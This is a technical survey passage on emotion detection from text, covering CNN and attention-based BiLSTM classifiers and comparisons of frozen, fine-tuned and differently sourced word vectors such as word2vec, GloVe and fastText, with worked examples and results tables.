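A filter one word wide with weights 2 and −1 and *b* = 0 gives 0, 0 and 1.4 for "She was livid", so the network keeps 1.4. It would still keep 1.4 in a thirty-word sentence, as long as no other word scored higher. Wider filters can also respond to word order. A filter three words wide has separate weights for each position, so training can make it give a positive score to "not very happy" and stay at zero for "I'm very happy".

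Kim used 100 filters for each of three widths (three, four and five words), so every sentence becomes 300 numbers, whatever its length. With 300-dimensional word vectors, these filters have about 360,000 weights.

### A bidirectional LSTM with attention

A recurrent network reads the words one after another and updates a vector, the hidden state, at each step: *h*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁). In the plain version, the corrections that training passes back through a long sentence tend to shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduces this problem with a separate memory *m* and three gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1:

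keepₜ = σ(*W*₁[*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁] + *b*₁)

addₜ = σ(*W*₂[*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁] + *b*₂)

outₜ = σ(*W*₃[*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁] + *b*₃)

*m*ₜ = keepₜ ⊙ *m*ₜ₋₁ + addₜ ⊙ tanh(*W*₄[*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁] + *b*₄)

*h*ₜ = outₜ ⊙ tanh(*m*ₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Where "keep" is close to 1 and "add" close to 0, the memory passes through a step almost unchanged. A "not" at the start of a sentence can therefore still affect the hidden state ten words later.

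A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) runs one LSTM from the first word to the last and another from the last to the first, and joins their hidden states for each word. In "She was livid", the forward state at "was" depends only on "She was", and the backward state only on "was livid".

Attention then combines the hidden states into a sentence vector. It is a weighted average whose weights come from the sentence itself. A small network *g* gives each hidden state a score, and a softmax over the words turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

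*e*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ) / Σₜ exp(*e*ₜ), *r* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ.

If "she" and "was" score 0 and "livid" scores 2, their weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79.

Researchers like attention because they can print the weights and see which words counted. Baziotis and colleagues shade the words of example tweets by weight and note that the darkest fit the emotion, such as "irritated" for anger and "mourn" for sadness. But the weights behind the shading can be nearly equal. In "i am actually very irritated", they all fall between 0.162 and 0.169, which is close to a plain average. The network for multi-label emotion is more selective. In a tweet about being excited to start a semester, "excited", "to" and "start" each have a weight of about 0.23, and the other eight tokens together have the remaining third. The weight on "to" doesn't mean that "to" expresses joy, since its hidden state also reflects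 "excited" beside it.

### The output layer and training

Whichever method produced the sentence vector *r*, the output layer has one row of weights for each emotion and computes

*z*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *r* + *b*ₖ.

Softmax or sigmoid then turns the scores into probabilities, as in a bag-of-words classifier. The Athens system has eleven sigmoid outputs for the multi-label task, one for each emotion, and a single sigmoid output for intensity, which also runs from 0 to 1.

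When each text has one correct emotion, training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to that emotion. The loss is 0.51 when *p* is 0.60 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.90. After each batch of sentences, the program works backwards from the output layer to calculate how the loss depends on each weight, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the word vectors are frozen, the embedding table doesn't change. Otherwise training updates the table too, but only the rows for words in the batch.

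### Too many numbers for too few sentences

The GloVe set trained on Wikipedia and newswire has 400,000 words with 300 numbers each, or 120 million numbers. Stanford's *Word Vectors II* (2019), a set of lecture notes, gives the number of adjustable weights in a simple classifier as

*C* · *d* + |*V*| · *d*,

where *C* is the number of classes, *d* the number of dimensions and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary. For six emotions, the first term is 1,800 and the second is 120 million. A few thousand labelled sentences cannot determine 120 million numbers, but they may be enough for 1,800.

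Training on a small data set leaves most of the table unchanged. The blog sentences that Aman and Szpakowicz labelled contain only about 5,000 different words, so training from a random start would adjust 1.5 million numbers. That is more than a thousand for each of the 1,290 emotional sentences, enough for a network to memorise its training data. The other 395,000 rows would keep their random starting values. If "livid" were among them, its vector might be (−0.3, 0.6), giving an anger score of −1.2.

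Collobert, Weston and colleagues met the same problem with far more labelled text (*Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, 2011). They trained networks to label words in newspaper text, for example by part of speech or as names, using 50-dimensional vectors for 100,000 words. The most common 15 per cent of the words made up about 90 per cent of the text, so most vectors received only a few corrections. After training on labelled text alone, the nearest neighbours of "France" in one network included "persuade" and "Blackstock". When they trained the vectors on 631 million words of Wikipedia, the nearest neighbours were "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany". Starting the labelling networks from vectors trained on Wikipedia and Reuters news raised F1 for recognising names from 81.5 to 88.7 per cent. Pre-training took seven weeks, but they had to do it only once for all their tasks.

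Pre-training also helps with unseen words such as "livid". Yoav Goldberg writes in *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) that this works only if the vectors capture the kind of similarity the task needs. For emotion detection, "livid" has to be close to "furious" because both express anger, not merely because both are adjectives that describe people.

Many emotion researchers nevertheless thought that neural networks were unsuitable for small data sets. For *Learning Emotion from 100 Observations*, Buechel, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) sent a questionnaire to 391 researchers who had published on emotion, but only 25 gave usable answers. The median respondent thought that a neural network with pre-trained word vectors needed 10,000 labelled examples to match older methods.

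Buechel and colleagues trained five kinds of network on four small data sets: 1,000 English news headlines, four sets of English tweets with at most 2,252 each, 718 Polish sentences and 192 Portuguese ones. The networks predicted emotion scores, and the study measured their Pearson correlation with human ratings. The average correlation was 0.28 when the networks learned word vectors from the labelled texts, starting from random values, and 0.63 when they used frozen pre-trained vectors. Nothing else about the networks differed, so this is strong evidence that the pre-trained vectors caused the gain.

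The same study also compared two linear models, one using counts of words and short phrases and the other using averaged vectors. The average correlation was 0.42 for the counts and 0.60 for the vectors. The gap was widest on the 192 Portuguese sentences, at 0.16 against 0.62. On the tweets, which had the most training data, the counts did slightly better, at 0.67 against 0.64. Buechel and colleagues also reduced the number of training headlines step by step. The performance of the CNN and the models based on averaged vectors held steady down to about 100 headlines, while that of the recurrent networks began to fall at about 300.

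It is less clear whether pre-trained vectors help when labels are plentiful. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, suggest that learning the vectors from scratch may then be best. But Cases, Luong and Potts (2017), in *On the Effective Use of Pretraining for Natural Language Inference*, found that GloVe and word2vec beat random starting vectors even on a large data set for judging how the meanings of two sentences are related. Emotion researchers rarely had enough labels for this to matter.

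### Kim's comparison of random, frozen and fine-tuned vectors

The experiment that did most to make pre-trained vectors a standard first layer was not about emotion. Kim tested the CNN described above on seven data sets of sentences, using the Google News word2vec vectors. Five of them concern positive and negative opinions, one separates subjective from objective sentences, and one sorts questions by type. The results are percentages of correct answers:

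| Data set | Sentences | Random, then trained | Frozen word2vec | Fine-tuned word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 10,662 | 76.1 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| Film reviews, 5 grades | 11,855 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes, no neutral | 9,613 | 82.7 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Subjective or objective | 10,000 | 89.6 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Question types | 5,952 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
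| Product reviews | 3,775 | 79.8 | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| Opinions in news | 10,606 | 83.4 | 89.6 | 89.5 |

Frozen vectors beat random ones on every data set, by 3.7 points on average. Kim had expected a gain but wrote that its size was a surprise. Fine-tuning the vectors added only 0.6 points on average, mostly from the five-grade film reviews.

The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Zhang and Wallace ran the CNN experiments many times with the same settings and data, and accuracy on the product reviews ranged from 82.95 to 84.56 per cent. Kim's 0.4-point loss from fine-tuning on that data set is well within this 1.6-point spread, but most of the gains over random vectors are much larger.

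Kim also tried a network with two copies of the vectors, one frozen and one fine-tuned, hoping the frozen copy would prevent overfitting, in which a network learns accidental patterns in its training data. This network did best on two of the seven data sets and worse than fine-tuning a single copy on the other five.

### A system for tweets

Baziotis and colleagues used all these parts in the 2018 competition on emotion in tweets. The intensity task had only about 2,000 labelled tweets per emotion, but unlabelled tweets were easy to collect.

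They gathered 550 million English tweets written between April 2014 and June 2017 and trained skip-gram vectors with 300 dimensions and five negative samples. They dropped words that occurred fewer than 20 times, which left a vocabulary of 800,000 words. Unlike the Google News vectors, these were trained on tweets, the same kind of text as the competition data.

To each vector they added ten numbers for valence, arousal, dominance, pleasantness, anger, sadness, fear, disgust, concreteness and familiarity. Psychologists had collected human ratings for some words, and a formula extended them to the rest:

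*v̂*(*w*) = α₀ + Σᵢ αᵢ · *v*(*t*ᵢ) · *S*(*t*ᵢ, *w*).

Here the *t*ᵢ are words with known ratings *v*(*t*ᵢ), *S* measures how similar the contexts of two words are, and the α values are weights learned from the rated words. If "furious" were the only rated word, with an anger rating of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to "livid", then "livid" would get an anger rating of 0.72 when α₀ = 0 and α₁ = 1.

The resulting table has 800,000 rows of 310 numbers, or 248 million in all. Baziotis and colleagues froze it and placed two BiLSTM layers with attention above it. The LSTM layers alone have about 2.6 million weights, still too many to learn well from 2,000 tweets. The team therefore first trained the network on 61,854 tweets from a sentiment competition a year earlier, labelled positive, neutral or negative. They then replaced the output layer with a new one for the emotion task and continued training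 on the emotion data.

The scores below are Pearson correlations for intensity and Jaccard indices for the multi-label task. Each BiLSTM score is an average over ten runs.

| System | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness | Multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.572 | 0.472 | 0.457 |
| Averaged word2vec | 0.654 | 0.632 | 0.636 | 0.631 | 0.454 |
| Averaged word2vec plus ten affect numbers | 0.656 | 0.636 | 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.448 |
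| BiLSTM, LSTM weights start at random | 0.757 | 0.736 | 0.731 | 0.748 | 0.579 |
| BiLSTM pre-trained on sentiment, LSTM weights frozen | 0.735 | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.727 | 0.524 |
| BiLSTM pre-trained on sentiment, LSTM weights fine-tuned | 0.772 | 0.727 | 0.764 | 0.767 | 0.579 |

In the fourth row, which Baziotis and colleagues label "random initialization", the LSTM weights start at random but the word vectors are pre-trained. The table contains no BiLSTM with random word vectors, so it does not show how much the pre-trained vectors helped the BiLSTM. The best evidence on this for emotion is the comparison by Buechel and colleagues.

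On intensity, averaged vectors beat the bag of words by about 0.12 on average, and a BiLSTM over the same vectors added another 0.10. On the multi-label task, averaged vectors gave no advantage, scoring 0.454 against 0.457 for the bag of words. Baziotis and colleagues explain that some words indicate an emotion so strongly that their presence is enough to assign the label, whereas intensity requires finer distinctions. Zhang and Wallace found a similar pattern outside emotion detection, where averaged vectors beat word and phrase counts on seven of nine data sets but did worse at classifying questions by type. They scored 83.6 per cent on that task against 88.0 for the counts, probably because words such as "who" and "when" largely decide the type.

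The ten affect numbers made little difference. They improved all four intensity scores by less than 0.005 and lowered the multi-label score. They also lowered four of the six other scores that Baziotis and colleagues report, which cover valence and intensity in graded classes. The ratings came from similar contexts, which the word2vec vectors already reflect, so they may have added little new information.

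Pre-training on sentiment improved results for anger, joy and sadness, slightly worsened them for fear and made no difference to the multi-label score. Baziotis and colleagues suspect that three sentiment classes were too coarse to prepare the network for eleven emotions. The pre-trained LSTM weights were useful mainly as a starting point for further training. When they were kept frozen, the network did worse than one trained from random weights on every task in the table except joy, where the two scored the same.

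The fine-tuned version came first of 35 in the multi-label task and second of 48 in emotion intensity.

### Frozen or fine-tuned word vectors

Baziotis and colleagues kept the word vectors frozen while fine-tuning the rest of the network. During training, the classifier learns to associate certain regions of the vector space with certain emotions. If training also moves the vectors, it moves only those of words in the labelled texts. A word that appears only in the test data keeps its old vector, which may now fall in the wrong region.

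In a simplified example of how this happens, "furious" and "livid" are each a complete text, the other five emotions score zero, and the weights and vectors start at the same values as before. Only "furious" occurs in the training data, and training has to raise its anger score from 1.7 to 3.4. Training can either double the weights and leave the vectors unchanged, or keep the weights and move the vector for "furious" to (1.58, −0.24).

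| | Anger weights | "furious" | "livid" | Probability of anger, "furious" | Probability of anger, "livid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, −1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Frozen vectors | (4, −2) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Moved vector | (2, −1) | (1.58, −0.24) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.86 | 0.45 |

A classifier can fit the training data equally well by changing its weights or by moving the word vectors. If the vectors are frozen, what it learns about "furious" carries over to "livid". If only the vector for "furious" moves, "livid" gains nothing. In practice, fine-tuning changes the weights and the vectors together, so it usually does less harm than this extreme case, but it can also do more. The Stanford notes describe a classifier that at first handles "Telly", "TV" and "Television" correctly. Fine-tuning on data that contains only "Telly" and "TV" moves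 those two words and shifts the boundary between the classes, leaving "Television" on the wrong side.

Baziotis and colleagues also added small random numbers to the word vectors during training. The network received a slightly different vector for "furious" each time, which made it less likely to rely on the exact values.

Fine-tuning helps when vectors learned from context alone give a word the wrong neighbours for the task. In the Google News vectors, the word nearest to "bad" is "good". After Kim fine-tuned them on film reviews, the nearest words to "bad" were "terrible", "horrible" and "lousy", and the nearest to "good" were "nice" and "decent". Fine-tuning also gives meaningful vectors to tokens that started with random values. The Google News set has no vector for the exclamation mark, but after training, the mark's neighbours included "beautiful" and "terrific".

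Experiments disagree about whether it is better to freeze the vectors or fine-tune them. Zhang and Wallace found that fine-tuned vectors beat frozen ones on all nine of their data sets, which cover opinions, question types, topics and irony. On emotion, Buechel and colleagues found that frozen vectors did better with every type of network, averaging 0.63 against 0.58 for fine-tuned ones. The most likely reason is the amount of data, since the emotion data sets had between 192 and 2,252 texts and most of those used by Zhang and Wallace had thousands more. The training procedure may also have exaggerated the difference. Zhang and Wallace held back a tenth of the training data and stopped training when results on it no longer improved. Buechel and colleagues had too little data for that and trained every network for 200 rounds, which gives fine-tuned vectors time to overfit.

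The Stanford notes advise fine-tuning only when the training set is large enough to cover most of the vocabulary. The fairy-tale and blog collections are far too small for that.

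## 2017 to 2019: which vectors worked best on emotion data

Published comparisons on emotion data differ on which pre-trained vectors worked best. The best vectors usually led by one or two percentage points, and many of the test sets were too small to measure a lead of that size reliably.

### What the competitions showed

Twenty-two teams entered the competition that *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* describes. They had 3,613 training tweets across four emotions, and predicted how strongly the writers of 3,142 other tweets felt the emotion in question. The organisers supplied a benchmark to beat, a support vector machine that used averaged word vectors and eleven lexicons. The vectors were skip-gram vectors with 400 dimensions, trained on ten million tweets. The organisers also ran the same program on each kind of input separately, with these Pearson correlations:

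| Input | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Short runs of characters | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Eleven lexicons | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Word vectors and lexicons | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The lexicons together scored highest, followed by the vectors, then the words and phrases. Most of the lexicons were weak individually. The best one, which links words to emotions through the hashtags in tweets, scored 0.53, and the worst scored 0.19. Adding vectors to the lexicons raised their score by 0.03. Without the lexicons, adding vectors to words and characters did not improve the score (0.48 for the combination), probably because the vectors' 400 numbers had little influence among thousands of other features.

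Seven teams beat the benchmark. The winning team, Prayas, reached 0.747 with a weighted average of five neural networks, using vectors trained on 400 million tweets. Fourteen of the 21 ranked teams used word vectors. Ten used GloVe and four used word2vec, while the organisers' list has no separate row for fastText. The top eight teams also used many more lexicons than the rest.

The 2018 competition was much larger, with 75 teams and 319 submissions across English, Arabic and Spanish. Mohammad and colleagues list word vectors, lexicons and word counts among the most common inputs. SeerNet won on English intensity with a score of 0.799. Its main features came from networks that turn a whole sentence into a vector, one of them trained to predict the emoji in tweets. The Athens team came second with 0.776, using its own word2vec vectors, and the median team scored 0.653. In Arabic, the EMA team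 combined vectors trained on Arabic tweets with older methods such as ridge regression, and came first in the multi-label task and third in intensity.

Both groups of organisers concluded that hand-built lexicons still improved systems based on neural networks. Neither group ranked word2vec, GloVe and fastText, and their results could not have been used to rank them, because the teams also used different networks, extra data and lexicons.

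### Swapping only the vectors

Polignano, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Word-Embeddings in Emotion Detection from Text*, compared word2vec, GloVe and fastText fairly by keeping the classifier and the data the same and changing only the vectors. The classifier was a network that passes the word vectors through a BiLSTM, an attention layer and a convolutional layer. They tested it on the ISEAR reports, on tweets from the 2018 competition and on short conversations from a 2019 one. FastText did better than the other two on the tweets and the conversations, by about 2 per cent on average, a statistically significant difference. The researchers did not report the same advantage on ISEAR.

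Vieira (2021), in *Recognizing Emotions in Short Texts*, a dissertation at the University of Lisbon, repeated the experiment on the tweets using the published code and scored 0.835, against 0.836 in the original. Vieira used only the fastText vectors, however, so the replication did not test the ranking. Many of the tweets contained hashtags that named an emotion, and when Vieira removed these, the score fell to 0.704. For fear, F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.39. Removing the hashtags changed the score about six times as much as changing the vectors had in the original experiment.

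Vieira also describes an experiment in which Batbaatar and colleagues (2019) tested one network on ten emotion data sets. The network beat the older models on nine of them. It did best with fastText on five of those nine and with other vectors on the remaining four.

Seyeditabari (2020), in *Detecting Discrete Emotions in Text Using Neural Networks*, used far more data, almost 1.4 million tweets labelled through their hashtags with one of seven emotions. Each emotion had its own yes-or-no classifier, built with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Seyeditabari tried several sets of vectors, noticed little difference, and reported the best two, fastText and ConceptNet Numberbatch. Numberbatch combines vectors learned from text with a database of common-sense relations between words. Average F1 was 80.3 per cent for fastText and 80.2 for Numberbatch. FastText did better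 on four emotions and Numberbatch on three.

The results changed in a later experiment in the same dissertation. Seyeditabari added attention to the network, and fastText led Numberbatch by about four points both with and without it. In the original network without attention, fastText averaged 80.6 and Numberbatch 76.3. Numberbatch's score on surprise had dropped from 75.4 to 64.1 since the first experiment. Seyeditabari suggests that Numberbatch's extra training loses some of what the vectors learned from text, but that would have hurt it in the first experiment as well. A change in the setup is a more likely explanation, perhaps in how the data was divided or how the program matched words to the vector file.

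*Text Emotion Recognition using Fast Text Word Embedding* (Devi, Renuka and colleagues, 2022) compared word2vec, GloVe and fastText on MELD, a collection of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. FastText was the most accurate, at 79.7 per cent with a bidirectional GRU. However, the paper names the GloVe file trained on 6 billion tokens but gives the details of a fastText file (two million words, 600 billion tokens and sub-word information). If the file name is right, the GloVe vectors were trained on a hundredth as much text as the fastText vectors.

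Other papers compared vectors as a small step in building a larger system. *A Sentiment-and-Semantics-Based Approach for Emotion Detection in Textual Conversations* (2017) found that GloVe gave the best average F1 in a simple LSTM. *GWU NLP Lab at SemEval-2019 Task 3* (2019) reports better results with fastText than with word2vec or GloVe on the same 2019 conversations that Polignano and colleagues used. *Cross-Cultural Polarity and Emotion Detection Using Sentiment Analysis and Deep Learning* (2020) used a system with two stages. FastText was best at the first, separating positive from negative texts, with 82.4 per cent against 81.5 for GloVe and 80.4 for GloVe trained on Twitter. The Twitter vectors were best at the second, identifying the particular emotion, by 0.9 to 2.4 points.

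| Comparison | Text | Network | Best vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Sentiment-and-Semantics-Based Approach* | conversations | LSTM | GloVe |
| Polignano and colleagues | tweets, conversations | BiLSTM, attention, CNN | fastText |
| *GWU NLP Lab* | conversations | GRU with attention | fastText |
| Seyeditabari, first experiment | tweets | GRU | no clear winner |
| *Cross-Cultural Polarity*, positive or negative | tweets | LSTM | fastText |
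| *Cross-Cultural Polarity*, particular emotion | tweets | LSTM | GloVe from Twitter |
| Devi and colleagues | television dialogue | GRU | fastText |

*Guilt by Association* (2021) derived emotion scores for single words directly from the vectors, without a classifier, and compared them with human ratings of intensity. The overall correlations were almost identical, at 0.254 for word2vec, 0.249 for fastText and 0.246 for GloVe. Of the three, word2vec did best on joy, GloVe on fear and fastText on anger.

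### Why the rankings disagree

Most of these comparisons use downloaded vectors, which differ in both training method and training text. The usual word2vec vectors were trained on news, while the largest English fastText set was trained on about six times as much web text. When fastText beats word2vec, the cause may be the method, the larger amount of text or the more informal language. Separating these causes would require training word2vec, GloVe and fastText on the same text, as Pennington and colleagues did with GloVe and word2vec for their analogy tests.

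The files also cover different words, and the usual ways of handling a missing word add noise. The network that Vieira rebuilt did not build a vector from the missing word's pieces. It used a vector selected from the whole collection, which could belong to a word with an unrelated meaning. FastText's best-known advantage, its ability to handle unseen words, therefore probably does not explain its lead in the original experiment.

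Coverage depends in turn on how the program splits and cleans the text. If a vector file has an entry for "can't" but the program removes apostrophes, the program looks up "cant", which may be missing or may have the vector of the noun meaning hypocritical talk. Replacing user names and web addresses with markers causes the same problem if the file uses different markers. A comparison that prepares the text to suit one file can therefore make another look worse.

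The number of dimensions often differs too. Stanford's Twitter vectors have at most 200, while most of the others have 300, and a network needs more weights to process longer vectors. *Cross-Cultural Polarity* names a Twitter file with 300 dimensions, a size Stanford did not release, so it is unclear which vectors performed best in the second stage.

Finally, if a researcher tunes the learning rate and layer sizes with one set of vectors and then swaps in the others, the first set has an advantage. The Athens team froze the vectors during training, but *GWU NLP Lab* reports that training failed to converge unless the vectors were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning changes the vectors, so it can narrow or reverse the differences between the original sets.

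### How large a difference a test set can reveal

Chance alone can produce a lead of one or two points. Suppose a system gives the right answer for a share *p* of *n* test texts. With a different random sample of the same kind of text, the share would be slightly different. The typical size of this variation is the standard error:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

About 95 per cent of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the system's true accuracy.

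The test set in Vieira's replication had 1,580 tweets, and Polignano and colleagues had scored 0.836 on it. That score is an F1 computed over all the answers together, which equals plain accuracy when every tweet has exactly one label and the system returns exactly one. The standard error is

√(0.836 × 0.164 / 1,580) = 0.0093,

so the margin is 1.96 × 0.0093, or 1.8 percentage points. The true accuracy could reasonably be anywhere from 81.8 to 85.4 per cent. Single emotions are much less certain. Only 229 of the tweets were labelled as fear, and the system found 70 per cent of them, with a margin of 5.9 points either way.

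A comparison is more precise when both systems are tested on the same tweets, because only the tweets that exactly one system gets right affect the difference between them. A lead of 2 points on 1,580 tweets is a lead of 32 tweets. Suppose exactly one system is right on 158 tweets, split 95 to 63. If the systems were equally good, the difference would have a standard error of √158, or 12.6 tweets. The lead is 2.5 times that, above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. But if exactly one system is right on 316 tweets, split 174 to 142, the same lead is only 1.8 times the standard error of 17.8, so it is not significant.

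The significant result that Polignano and colleagues reported is therefore plausible. But a significance test of this kind accounts only for the choice of tweets, not for the variation between identical training runs that Zhang and Wallace measured, which was almost as large as fastText's lead. To show that one set of vectors is better, researchers need to train the network several times with each set and compare the average scores.

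Measuring an accuracy of 0.836 to within half a percentage point would take about 21,000 test texts. Seyeditabari's data set is the only one compared here that clearly comes near this. A tenth of it was held back for testing, which gave a margin of roughly 0.3 points for joy (about 79,000 tweets) and 1.6 points for surprise (about 2,700). The labels came from hashtags, so the test measures how well the system predicts the hashtag, which is not always the emotion a human reader would choose.

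### Choosing a set

The evidence slightly favours fastText, which won more of the comparisons than word2vec or GloVe. It also builds vectors from pieces of words, which suits misspelled text and languages with many word forms. Its lead may come from the size of its training text. The emotion results are broadly consistent with the 2018 review by Seyeditabari and colleagues, which cited 2015 tests by Levy and colleagues to support its claim that the common embedding models perform similarly.

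Other decisions mattered more than which pre-trained vectors a system used. In the experiments by Buechel and colleagues, using pre-trained vectors at all made a far larger difference, and in the 2017 competition, adding lexicons to the vectors raised the average correlation from 0.55 to 0.66. Matching the vectors to the text also makes sense. Prayas and the Athens team did this by using vectors trained on tweets, but their results don't show how much this alone helped.

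With enough labelled data, word vectors may not be the best choice. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) used two much larger collections, one of 58,000 Reddit comments with 28 labels and one drawn from 33 million messages that their writers had tagged with their own feelings. Word counts, weighted to give less importance to words found in many texts, did better than fastText vectors.

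Newer comparisons do not change the ranking. *Mental Multi-class Classification on Social Media* (2025) reports that LSTMs with word2vec or GloVe had an F1 of 0 per cent in almost every category of mental-health post. Such a score usually means that the network gave nearly every text the same label. The training probably failed, since LSTMs with static vectors had worked on emotion data for years. *An empirical investigation into the properties of standard word embeddings* (2026) found that a network did best when training updated the pre-trained vectors along with the other layers, but it used reviews labelled for sentiment and concerns fine-tuning more than the choice between word2vec, GloVe and fastText.

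## 2013 to 2019: why happy and sad get similar vectors, and attempts to correct it

Word2vec, GloVe and fastText often give words for opposite feelings similar vectors, because people use those words in similar sentences. Both "happy" and "sad" can follow "felt", "so" and "looked", and come before "about" and "that". Under the distributional hypothesis, words that share contexts have similar meanings, but opposites share contexts too.

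In GloVe, the difference between two word vectors reflects how much more often a neighbouring word occurs near one word than near the other. "Felt" and "about" are roughly as common near "happy" as near "sad", so they do little to separate the two vectors. Only a few neighbours, such as "funeral", distinguish the feelings, so the vectors differ in a few directions and agree in most others. Their cosine similarity is high because it is computed over all directions.

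In *Learning Sentiment-Specific Word Embedding for Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2014) note that similar vectors for "good" and "bad" help a program label parts of speech, since the two words play the same grammatical role. But they call the similarity a disaster for sentiment analysis.

### How close the opposites are

Agrawal and colleagues compared the cosine similarities of four pairs of words in GloVe and in word2vec's CBOW vectors:

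| Pair | Relation | GloVe | CBOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy, joy | similar feeling | 0.601 | 0.355 |
| happy, sad | opposite feeling | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| cry, weep | similar feeling | 0.605 | 0.574 |
| cry, laugh | opposite feeling | 0.657 | 0.403 |

In GloVe, "happy" is closer to "sad" than to "joy", and "cry" is closer to "laugh" than to "weep". The same is true of "happy" in CBOW, but there "cry" is closer to "weep". Grammar probably explains part of the result for "happy", since "happy" and "sad" are adjectives and "joy" is a noun.

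A cosine similarity of 0.6 is high for word vectors. *Do Word Embeddings Really Understand Loughran-McDonald's Polarities?* (2021), a study of financial news, found that the average similarity between positive words and randomly chosen words was close to zero. It also found that shorter vectors made positive words more similar both to each other and to negative words. Shorter vectors have less room to record differences in context.

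"Happy" and "sad" are an extreme case, however. Words for the same emotion are closer on average than words for opposite emotions. *Emotional Embeddings* (Seyeditabari, Tabari and colleagues, 2019) used a list of about 140 emotion words, nearly all nouns, that psychologists had sorted into six groups. In GloVe, the average cosine similarity between a joy word and a sadness word was 0.23, against 0.38 for two words in the same group. In word2vec, the figures were 0.32 and 0.45.

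Yu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Refining Word Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis*, measured how often words with similar vectors have opposite sentiment. They used a lexicon of 13,915 English words that people had rated for valence from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral. For each word, they found the ten other lexicon words with the highest cosine similarity and counted those on the opposite side of 5. For "good", these were "bad" and "lousy", or 20 per cent. The average was 24.3 per cent for word2vec and 24.0 per cent for GloVe. Kasri, Birjali and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Word Embeddings with Sentiment Information for Sentiment Analysis*, cite a figure of about 30 per cent from a 2018 article by the same group.

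If vectors carried no information about sentiment, about half of a word's nearest neighbours would have the opposite polarity. A quarter is much better, but it is still a serious error rate for anyone who assumes that words with similar vectors express similar feelings. *Evaluating Lexical Similarity to build Sentiment Similarity* likewise compared closeness in word vectors with several opinion lexicons and concluded that closeness is a poor guide to similar sentiment.

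Word vectors capture specific emotions less well than polarity. Agrawal and colleagues used DepecheMood, a lexicon that scores 37,000 words for eight emotions, to check how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours shared its main emotion. The share was 35.5 per cent for word2vec and 35.1 per cent for GloVe. Errors in the lexicon may explain some of the mismatches. Its makers derived it automatically from tagged web pages, and *Guilt by Association* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between its scores and human ratings of emotion intensity.

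### Training vectors with emotion labels

One remedy is to add a second training objective besides predicting context. Tang and colleagues collected ten million tweets from April 2013, half with happy emoticons such as ":)" and half with sad ones such as ":(". They used the emoticons as noisy labels, which required no manual annotation.

Their program takes a short run of words *t* from a tweet and makes a corrupted copy *t*′ by replacing the middle word with a random one. A small network computes two scores for each run from its word vectors. The score *f* should be high for natural word sequences, and the score *g* should be high for positive ones. Training reduces a weighted sum of two losses:

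context loss = max(0, 1 − *f*(*t*) + *f*(*t*′))

sentiment loss = max(0, 1 − δ*g*(*t*) + δ*g*(*t*′))

total = α · context loss + (1 − α) · sentiment loss

Here δ is 1 for a tweet with a happy emoticon and −1 for one with a sad emoticon. Suppose "so good today" comes from a happy tweet and has *g* = 0.4, while its corrupted copy has 0.1. The sentiment loss is 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7, and training raises the first score and lowers the second until the first is at least 1 higher. For "so bad today" in a sad tweet, training instead lowers the phrase's score and raises that of its corrupted copy. The two phrases differ only in the middle word, so the network can give them different scores only if "good" and "bad" have different vectors.

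Tang and colleagues then trained a classifier on tweets that people had labelled positive or negative. Macro-F1 was 83.7 per cent with the new vectors and 73.2 with word2vec. Of the 100 lexicon words nearest to a given word, the share with the same polarity rose from 66 to 77 per cent. Results were best when α was between 0.5 and 0.6 and dropped sharply at α = 1, where only the context loss remains. The word2vec vectors were trained on the same ten million tweets, so the results are weak evidence about the vectors that most researchers downloaded, which were trained on billions of words.

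Emoji offer a finer set of labels. DeepMoji, a network released in 2017, learned to predict which of 64 emoji a tweet contained. *SoftMCL* (2024) describes it as a bidirectional LSTM trained from scratch on almost a billion tweets. *Emoji-Powered Representation Learning for Cross-Lingual Sentiment Classification* (2018) fine-tuned ordinary vectors on emoji prediction. Before fine-tuning, cosine similarity did not separate a sample of positive and negative words. Afterwards, it grouped every word correctly except "sure", which people in the collected text used with both positive and negative words.

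Agrawal and colleagues wanted emotion-specific word vectors that did not depend on tweets. They labelled about 200,000 Amazon product reviews with two lexicons, WordNet-Affect and the NRC Emotion Lexicon. Each word in a review added one point to every emotion the lexicon listed for it, and the emotion with the most points became the label. They broke ties at random and kept a review only when both lexicons gave the same label.

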